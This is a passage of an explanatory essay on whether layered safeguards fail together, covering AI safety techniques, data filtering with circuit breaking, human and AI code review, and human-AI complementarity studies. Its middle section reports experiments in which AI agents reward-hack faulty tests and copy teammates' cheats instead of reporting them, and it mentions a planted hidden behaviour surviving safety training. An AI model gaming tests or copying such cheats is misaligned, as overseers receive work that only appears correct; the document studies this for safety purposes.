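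Dung and Mai recommend favouring techniques that fail under different conditions, even over more reliable ones that share the usual weaknesses. Debate and representation engineering look like a good pair because, in theory, problems with generalisation are the only weakness they share. Scientist AI has few weaknesses but would probably be less capable than ordinary models, so they suggest that publicly funded projects develop it. They also want more research on generalisation, since problems with it threaten six of the seven techniques, and more caution in building powerful systems if the safeguards' weaknesses turn out to overlap heavily.

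### Which overlaps are argued and which are measured

Dung and Mai say that most of the entries in their table are arguments. The best-supported entry is emergent misalignment in models trained with human feedback, which researchers have observed in experiments. Dung and Mai infer that AI feedback has the same weakness because it changes a model in a similar way. They also cite an experiment that tested several layers together, in which three standard kinds of safety training failed to remove a hidden behaviour that researchers had planted in a model. The case that debate resists deception rests on mathematical proofs with idealised assumptions, and whether debate works in practice is an open question.

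Techniques that nobody has used at scale may look better than they are, because their faults have had no chance to appear in practice. Dung and Mai know of no leading system trained by iterated amplification. In their table, they mark this technique as free of deception and collusion, but they write in the text that it may be prone to both. The cost condition also differs from the other six because it concerns whether developers will use a technique, not whether it works.

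Knowing that two techniques can fail under the same condition doesn't show how often they fail together, so we can't calculate a coincident-failure ratio from the table. The table would look the same in both of the following cases. Suppose there is a 20% chance that models become deceptive early, that each technique then fails half of the time, independently of the other, and that neither fails otherwise. Each technique fails 10% of the time overall, and both fail 5% of the time, which is five times what independence would predict. But if deception is certain and each technique independently fails 10% of the time, both fail only 1% of the time, as independence predicts.

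*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) tested whether pairs of safeguards that work while a model is in use were weak against the same kinds of harmful request. The strongest correlation, 0.646 out of a possible 1, was between two probes, which look for signs of harm in a model's internal activity. This was only 0.026 above the study's baseline, so there was little sign that the probes' similar design caused the overlap, even though one would expect two probes that read the same model and learned from the same examples to fail together.

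Some requests may be harder for every safeguard, as some inputs were for the 27 programs. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026), which examined fixed rules and AI checks on agents' actions, could not separate shared weaknesses from differences in difficulty. The share of harmful requests that gets past both layers is the same whatever the cause, but the cause matters to a developer choosing the next layer. A safeguard with a different design can avoid a shared weakness but may still fail on a request that is hard for all of them.

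### Two safeguards tested separately and together

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues measured how well two safeguards worked alone and together. They trained several fairly small language models from scratch. For some, they first removed documents related to dangerous biology from the training text. They also applied circuit breaking to some models, a later round of training that scrambles how a model processes a chosen subject. They tested the models on multiple-choice questions about biology related to weapons but harmless in itself.

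Filtering the data took less than 1% of the computing used for training, and the models showed no loss of unrelated abilities. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much tampering as models protected only by later training. But circuit breaking protected the models in one kind of test where filtering did not help. Models with both safeguards did best across the tests.

This is the kind of diversity that Littlewood and Miller hoped for in software. Filtering keeps a model from learning about a subject, while circuit breaking interferes with the model's use of it, so it makes sense that the two have different weaknesses. But no combination worked in every test. The study also doesn't report how much more often both safeguards failed together than they would have if their failures were independent, and it covers only one subject.

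O'Brien and colleagues tried a further safeguard, training some models on deliberately false biology to suppress any dangerous knowledge that remained. This was not clearly better than filtering alone, and it often raised the filtered models' scores on the test of dangerous knowledge. They suspect that text that sounded like biology helped the models guess the answers. If so, the test had become a worse measure of danger, and the higher scores may not mean that the models had become more dangerous.

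### Cheating that spreads among AI agents

Companies increasingly run AI agents in teams that share their work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) found that when one agent cheats, its teammates often copy it instead of acting as an additional safeguard by reporting it. This kind of cheating, called reward hacking, means exploiting a flaw in how work is graded instead of doing the task properly. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them using one OpenAI model.

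Each agent got a programming problem with a faulty test, which a correct program would fail. The instructions forbade tailoring code to the tests and told agents to report any task they could not complete. An honest agent could therefore submit correct code that failed the test, or report that it could not complete the task. Agents in teams could also open a record of their teammates' earlier code, which an automatic check had marked as accepted or rejected.

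Among agents working alone, 7% cheated, compared with 33% of agents in teams in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced the difference to a sentence in the team instructions saying that code which passed the visible tests would be accepted. Once agents saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% of them cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

These figures show why four agents are not necessarily four layers. If four agents each cheated 7% of the time, independently, all four would cheat on about one problem in 42,000. If each instead cheated 94% of the time after seeing an accepted cheat, all four would cheat on 78% of problems. The faulty test is a common cause here, because it rejects honest work and then marks the cheat as accepted where all the agents can see it.

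In one experiment, adding an AI reviewer caught nearly all cheating but did not stop later workers from cheating. The reviewer used the same model as the workers and approved only 1 of 172 cheats (under 1%). The next worker then saw the cheat in the record, nearly always marked as rejected, and 59 of these 172 workers (34%) cheated.

Vaid concludes that rejecting a cheat gives little protection, but the experiment had no comparison group of agents who saw no cheat. In other experiments with the same model, between 0% and 44% of agents cheated without seeing a cheat, depending on the instructions and set-up, so we can't tell how much of the 34% came from seeing the rejected code. Stronger evidence comes from experiments that changed only the label on an identical cheat. Most agents copied the cheat even when it was marked as rejected, though fewer did so than when it was marked as accepted.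 Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%.

Honest agents could reduce cheating if they spoke up early. After a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated if the record had not yet labelled the cheat, but 82% did if the record had already labelled it as accepted. In another experiment, without labels, 61 of 80 agents cheated when nobody warned them, 12 did after one warning and 2 after two. Here additional agents did act as layers, because they said what the others had not, that the test was wrong. Honest agents who stayed silent could increase cheating. After seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test, 14% of agents cheated, compared with none of those who saw an empty record.

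In Vaid's networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. But this happened on only one of the two problems Vaid used; on the other, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Results also varied by model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, though Vaid notes that another team found an earlier Claude model copying cheats far more often than a GPT model. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so they show how cheating can spread but not how often it starts in real teams.

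Vaid recommends marking work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests. Removing rejected cheats from the shared record might also help, though Vaid has not tested this. Having a checking agent judge the work before it sees the record would go further, by restoring separate judgement, but language models would still tend to make the same mistakes even without any contact with each other.

### Human reviewers and AI-written code

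Programmers have long checked each other's code before it goes into a product, and AI now produces code faster than they can read it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technology chief set a goal of doubling the number of pull requests, or proposed code changes, that each engineer completed. The company reached that goal ten months later, when AI was writing about 90% of the changes. The paper attributes roughly a 1.5-fold increase to individual developers' use of AI, but the study couldn't determine how much of the rest was due to AI.

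The total number of changes rose 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The company made up the difference mostly with automated review:

| Share of changes that received | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

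The share of changes that developers later undid did not rise. This is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, since much more badly broken code would probably have led to more reversals. He and colleagues also found that, in the two weeks after an AI-written change, authors were no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature.

The revert rate leaves out some missed defects, however, because developers revert a change only if they notice a fault and choose to undo the whole change. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 changes have a serious defect. If reviewers catch 30, developers might later notice and revert 10 of the remaining 20. If overworked reviewers catch only 20, developers might later notice and revert 10 of the remaining 30. The revert rate is the same in both cases, but the second leaves 20 unnoticed defects in the product instead of 10. Developers might notice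 a smaller share of the defects in the second case if they know the code less well because fewer of them have read it.

Counting reverts also misses faults that developers fix with a new change, and code that works but is hard to maintain. Bug fixes per developer grew 2.6-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for all changes. Developers may have been fixing old problems or repairing new AI-written code, and the data don't distinguish the two. Even if quality held up, the study doesn't show whether automated review caught the faults that human reviewers used to catch, or whether human reviewers had been catching few faults that would have led to a revert.

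Human review is also less common when contributors automate more. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined publicly available AI software from 224 organisations. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of changes with no trace of AI. The rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for AI-assisted changes. This gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor, so it may reflect who uses AI rather than how reviewers treat AI-written code. Among the most heavily automated contributors, the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

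People who review code often have an AI's help. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% of developers used AI to understand a change or guide their review. This may help them find more faults, but the AI is then advising the reviewer instead of the two judging the code separately, which creates a risk of automation bias.

### What AI and human reviewers find

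Several recent comparisons suggest that people and AI notice different problems. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) studied reviews of the instruction files that tell coding agents how to work on a project. Formatting accounted for 19.0% of the AI reviewers' comments and 2.8% of people's, while missing content accounted for 5.4% of the AI reviewers' comments and 24.6% of people's. In 109 of the 139 cases where both had reviewed the same AI-written file, a person raised a concern that the AI had missed.

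The study then gave three AI reviewers the same changes and access to the whole project. They reproduced between 1.3% and 3.9% of 1,912 concerns that people had raised. This is weaker evidence against AI reviewers than it sounds, because the scoring was strict and gave them no credit for real problems that people had overlooked. The study also covered instructions, not ordinary program code. A reviewer can see a formatting error in the file, but judging whether a rule should exist takes knowledge of the project that may not be written down.

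*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) analysed 278,790 conversations from reviews of ordinary code. Developers adopted 16.6% of the AI agents' suggestions, a significantly lower share than they adopted from human reviewers. The adoption rate alone doesn't show whether they were right to reject the rest or dismissed good advice, as the London panels did with correct flags on mammograms.

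An AI reviewer seems most useful where people have looked least. In *Philosophical Dispositions as Behavioral Constraints for AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026), 82% of the AI's findings were new when human reviewers had left three comments or fewer. This is partly automatic, because a short list of human comments leaves little for the AI to duplicate. The AI also missed 156 problems that people had found. *A Governance Methodology Layer for AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026) reports a case in which the human and AI reviewers had no findings in common, so together they found more than either alone, but the case involved only eight items.

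These studies make it plausible that a person and an AI reviewing code separately would together catch more defects than the better of the two would alone. To confirm this, researchers would need code with a known set of defects, so that they could count the defects both reviewers missed as well as those each one found.

How a company uses an AI's review also affects which defects are caught. *More Effort or a Different Model?* (2026) tested AI reviewers on patches (small code changes) that looked right but were wrong. One reviewer, Claude Haiku, accepted 28 wrong patches at its high effort setting, but named the defect in 16 of those reviews. It may have judged that the task did not require the behaviour the patch got wrong. A company that acted only on the verdicts would miss all 28 defects, but a person who read the comments could catch 16. At the company He and colleagues studied, people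 approved about half of all changes without commenting, so it is unclear whether they had read the AI's review.

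## Experiments comparing people with AI against the better of the two

To show that people and an AI complement each other, researchers have to measure how well each does alone and how well they do together. Many studies, including the MASAI breast-screening trial and those in Penda's clinics, never test the AI alone. They can show that AI helps people, but not that people with AI do better than the AI alone, because people who simply copied a more accurate AI would also score higher than they did without it.

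*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes two experiments of the same design that would both have looked like successes without a test of the AI alone. In one, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with an AI's advice, but the AI alone was right 73% of the time, so involving people made the results worse. In the other, people identifying birds in photographs were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI's advice, which was also better than the 73% the AI achieved alone.

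### Experiments up to 2023

Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 370 comparisons from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They expressed each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the spread (standard deviation) of individual scores, corrected for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one.

People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64, but worse than whichever of people or AI did better alone, by 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). The second comparison is slightly harsh on the combination because the higher of two measured scores is often partly luck, though this hardly matters when one score is much higher than the other.

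Results varied widely around this average, depending on whether people or the AI did better alone. Where people were better, the combination outperformed them by 0.46, but where the AI was better, the combination did 0.54 worse than the AI alone. Results also varied by type of task. When people chose from fixed options, the combination did 0.27 worse than the better of the two. When they created something, such as a text or an image, it did 0.19 better, but there were only 34 such comparisons and the gain could be due to chance.

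Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. A simpler possible explanation is that people made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems, so when they were better than the AI, the stronger side nearly always had the final say. Training might help if people misjudge when to trust the AI, but if the problem is that the weaker side decides, it would be better to let the AI make the final decision.

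Explaining the AI's advice or showing its confidence made no significant difference. Only three experiments gave people and the AI separate parts of the task. On average they showed a small gain over the better of the two, but this too could have been due to chance.

### Newer experiments with generative AI

The same team has since automated its review. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) describes a system of AI agents that finds new experiments, reads them and updates the averages. By 26 October 2026 it had covered 420 papers on generative AI, nearly all of them new to the team. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53, but fell 0.35 short of the better of people alone and AI alone (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.52). This range overlaps heavily with the earlier one, so the loss has not clearly grown, but there is no sign that it has disappeared.

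Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included a test of the AI alone. The loss shrinks to 0.20 without the experiments the team flagged as outliers. Small experiments showed larger gains over people alone, so the 0.53 may be too high. The review includes only peer-reviewed papers, so most of the AI models in it are probably well behind the best current ones.

Vaccaro and colleagues checked the agents' work by having an AI model from a different developer redo samples of it. Its decisions matched 90% of the first screening decisions, and it found no wrong figures in the results from 30 papers. The team warns that models from different families can still make similar errors, as Kim and colleagues found with multiple-choice questions.

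Combinations of people and AI did better when they handled different parts of the work. This finding comes from an exploratory comparison between experiments, which may have differed in other ways.

Some recent experiments did find complementarity. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), people answered questions with the help of more than one AI. People alone got just over a third of the answers right and a randomly chosen AI a little over half, but the teams got 81.7%. Choosing the team's best AI for each question in hindsight would have got only about three quarters right. The people were much weaker than the AIs, which usually led to a loss in the earlier experiments, but they often recognised a right answer they could not have produced.

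Pooling separate answers can also work. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports on a study of over 40,000 diagnoses that people and AI systems made for more than 2,100 written cases. Mixed groups were more accurate than people or AI systems alone, because people and AI systems made different errors.

### Three conditions for complementarity

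Whether people and AI together can be more accurate than either alone depends on how accurate each is, how much their errors overlap, and whether anyone can tell which is right when they disagree. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, measured all three. They collected answers from 416 online raters to 3,957 questions, such as whether an AI is lying or whether an agent's plan is dangerous. At least three raters answered each question, and the most common answer counted as the human answer. The table compares it with the one Anthropic's Sonnet model gave alone. The last column, calculated from accuracy figures in the paper, is for raters who first saw three possible answers from Sonnet.

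| Who was right | People working alone | People shown Sonnet's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 49.8% | 54.6% |
| Only the people | 12.7% | 7.1% |
| Only the AI | 15.5% | 10.7% |
| Neither | 22.0% | 27.6% |

People working alone were right on 62.5% of the questions and the AI on 65.3%. Someone who always knew which side to believe would get 78.0%, a gain of 12.7 points over the AI. In general, the largest possible gain over the better side is the share of questions that only the weaker side gets right:

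largest gain = min(only people right, only AI right)

A person and an AI working together can beat the better of the two only when the weaker one corrects the stronger one's mistakes. If the AI is right 99% of the time, adding a person can raise accuracy by at most one percentage point.

Overlap between people's errors and the AI's further limits how much people can add. If the errors had been independent, people would have been right on 62.5% of the AI's errors, or 21.7% of all questions, and both would have been wrong on 13.0%. In fact, people were right where the AI was wrong on 12.7% of questions, and both were wrong on 22.0%. The 9-point difference is the covariance from the formula for two checkers, and the coincident-failure ratio is about 1.7. People still complemented an AI better than a second AI did. The correlation between errors was 0.41 for people and a model, compared with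 0.60 for Sonnet and Google's Gemini.

The remaining condition is the hardest to meet. People and the AI disagreed on 28.2% of the questions, and the AI was right in 55% of those disagreements. Whoever settles them must be right more than 55% of the time to beat the AI alone, so choosing at random would give worse results.

Shi and colleagues tried to settle disagreements between people and AI automatically, mostly by comparing how confident each was. Across 260 set-ups, the best rule for each set-up scored on average 0.3 points below the better of the two alone, even though they chose the rule after seeing the results. Confidence was a weak guide to who was right. Sonnet stated higher confidence for a right answer than for a wrong one about 73% of the time, where chance would give 50%. For people, using agreement among raters as the measure of confidence, the figure was only 64%.

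Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, prove a general version of this condition. Suppose that whenever the person and the machine agree, their shared answer stands. The combination then beats both if, and only if, two things are true:

- When the final decision sides with the person against the machine, the person is right more often than not.
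- When it sides with the machine against the person, the machine is right more often than not.

If the machine is more accurate than the person, the two together need to be compared only with the machine. They outperform it only if people correct more of the machine's errors than they create by overruling it.

Campagner and colleagues made this comparison in seven studies in which clinicians made a diagnosis, saw an AI's answer and then made a final decision. In three studies, clinicians using the AI were more accurate than either alone, by about 1.5 to 9 points. Clinicians alone were more accurate than the AI in those three studies and less accurate in the other four.

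The failure in those four studies seems to have come mostly from clinicians trusting the AI too little. The paper calls it a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it, but the paper's counts suggest nearly the opposite. When the clinician had started with a wrong diagnosis and the AI offered the right one, the clinician rejected it in 1,339 of 2,016 cases (66%). When the clinician was right and the AI wrong, the clinician gave in only 169 times out of 1,188 (14%). The clinicians may have distrusted the AI partly because they had already committed themselves to an answer, and telling them to be more sceptical would have made things worse.

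### How assistance makes people's errors more like the AI's

In Shi and colleagues' experiment, seeing Sonnet's suggestions hardly changed people's accuracy, which went from 62.5% to 61.7%, but it did change which questions they got right. Their accuracy rose by 7.3 points on questions Sonnet answered correctly and fell from 36.7% to 20.6% on questions it got wrong. As the table shows, the share of questions that people got right and Sonnet got wrong fell from 12.7% to 7.1%. A judge who always picked the right answer when the two disagreed could therefore reach at most 72.4%, down from 78.0%.

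The suggestions barely changed the raters' average accuracy, but they cut the number of AI errors the raters corrected by nearly half.

The researchers had tried to prevent this by putting the three possible answers in random order and hiding how confident Sonnet was, but these measures did not help much. On the lie-detection questions, when Sonnet's first choice was wrong but one of the others was right, raters who picked from the list chose the right one only 11% of the time.

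Another method split each question into smaller parts and let people answer the parts where Gemini's confidence was low. Overall accuracy rose to 64.5%, but accuracy where Gemini was wrong fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. On one set of questions, Gemini had already filled in 96% of the parts, so people were mostly reviewing its answers.

The loss was smaller on the task closest to a safety check. Raters working alone missed 10.3% of the unsafe plans, while those who saw Sonnet's suggestions missed 18.8% and those who used the other method missed 15.1%. With either kind of help, raters were better at recognising safe plans.

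The researchers collected the data for each condition in a separate study and cannot show that they assigned raters at random, so the groups in these comparisons may have differed. They also chose question sets on which AI models often fail, so people had more to correct than they would in most everyday work. But Taib and colleagues found the same pattern when the same radiologists read mammograms with and without AI.

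Shi and colleagues suggest asking people for their own answer before showing them the AI's. They also cite work by Jain and others in which people relied on an AI more sensibly when they saw the evidence it had found but not its verdict.

### Fake photographs as legal evidence

Weakly correlated errors between people and AI help only if someone can use the differences. *Can You Trust What You See?* (Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef, 2026) tested whether people and AI models could recognise AI-generated photographs of the kind used in small disputes, such as pictures of damaged parcels or spoiled food. Six image generators each made a fake version of every photograph in a set of 200 real ones, giving 1,400 images in total. Four AI models judged all the images, and 136 people without forensic training judged 20 each.

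People rejected 35.8% of the real photographs as fake and missed 34.6% of the fakes. The models never rejected a real photograph but missed 56% of the fakes on average. The models tended to be right or wrong on the same images, with correlations of 0.66 to 0.84. All four missed the same 38.8% of the fakes, compared with about 10% if their errors had been independent. The correlation between people and any one model was only 0.26 to 0.34.

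This probably understates how much people and models overlap, because each fake had little more than one human judgement on average, and chance in who saw it would weaken any correlation. Still, people noticed some things that the models missed. One fake showed burnt toast served with fresh raw tomatoes. A participant rejected it because nobody would serve burnt food that way, but all four models labelled it real with high confidence. The models also correctly labelled some real receipts that people distrusted because of natural creases.

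Tan and colleagues report that most people were right on 18.8% of the images where most models were wrong, and that the reverse happened on 10.4%. Both groups were wrong on 15.2%, so no rule for choosing between them could get more than 84.8% right. The study did not test a working combination of people and models.

One simple rule is to reject a photograph if either a person or Gemini 3 Flash, the most accurate model, flags it. If their errors were independent, this rule would catch 85% of the fakes but also reject 36% of the real photographs. With equal numbers of each, it would be right about 75% of the time, compared with 79% for the model alone.

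Confidence ratings might help to separate good flags from bad ones, but only when people give the ratings. People were correct about 30% of the time when they rated their confidence 2 out of 7 and 82% of the time when they rated it 7. The models became less accurate as their stated confidence rose. GPT-5.1 was correct on 65% of the images when it rated its confidence 5 and on only 29% when it rated it 7.

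### When the AI becomes much more accurate

Even an AI that adds useful information can make a person's decisions worse. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) explains this with the example of a doctor who receives an AI's diagnosis. If both rely on the same test results, the AI's agreement partly repeats what the doctor already knows. A doctor who treats it as new evidence counts those results twice and becomes too sure of what they show. A perfectly rational doctor would allow for the overlap, so seeing the AI's answer could not make their decisions worse on average.

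In a later paper, the same group worked out when each arrangement is best. Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, describe a person who simply adds the two pieces of evidence:

combined evidence = person's evidence + trust × AI's evidence

The evidence is measured in log-odds, and a trust of 1 means taking the AI's evidence at face value. Suppose a person is right 76% of the time, has a trust of 1 and already knows half of what the AI knows. By the formulas, the pair does better than either alone until the AI reaches about 82% accuracy, after which the AI does better alone. If the person already knows 90% of what the AI knows, the pair does better than either alone only when the AI is between about 74% and 77% accurate. Below that range, using the AI makes the person less accurate.

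Trusting an AI less reduces the harm from a weak one but loses more of the benefit of a strong one. If a person shares half of the AI's knowledge and gives its evidence a quarter of its face value, the person does worse than the AI alone once the AI is about 78% accurate. Kong and colleagues conclude that a strong enough AI will always do better alone if people keep combining evidence this way.

The study compared the theory with data from people answering multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. People gave an answer, saw an AI's answer and could then change theirs. Their accuracy rose from 61.2% to 82.4%, a large gain over people alone, but that is an easier comparison than with the better of the two. With the weaker AI, Llama-3.1-8b, people got 79.5% right and the AI alone got 78.7%, no clear difference. With GPT-4o, people got 85.1%, less than the 88.4% GPT-4o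 got alone. Both models are far behind today's best.

People gave the AI's evidence only about a quarter of the weight it deserved. Kong and colleagues simulated a rule that chose whichever answer was more likely to be right. It chose GPT-4o's answer in 92% of disagreements, compared with 70% for people, and accuracy rose to 87.7%, still slightly below GPT-4o alone. When the AI was Llama, the rule did worse than people did, probably because people could read Llama's reasoning and spot mistakes.

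Shi and colleagues' figures can be used to estimate how people's contribution would shrink as the AI improved. Suppose the AI's accuracy rose from 65.3% to 95%, while people still got 62.5% of all questions right, including 37% of those the AI got wrong. People would then be right and the AI wrong on 1.8% of the questions, down from 12.7%, and the AI would be right and people wrong on about 34%. When the two disagreed, the person would be right only about one time in 20. If people wrongly overruled the AI on 2% of the questions, that would cancel out the whole benefit of including them.

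That 1.8% could still matter a lot if it included the most dangerous errors. But to find it, people would need a better reason to doubt the AI than the fact that they disagree with it. They are more likely to have one if they can get evidence the AI lacks, as the clinical officer in Nairobi did when she listened to the baby's heart.
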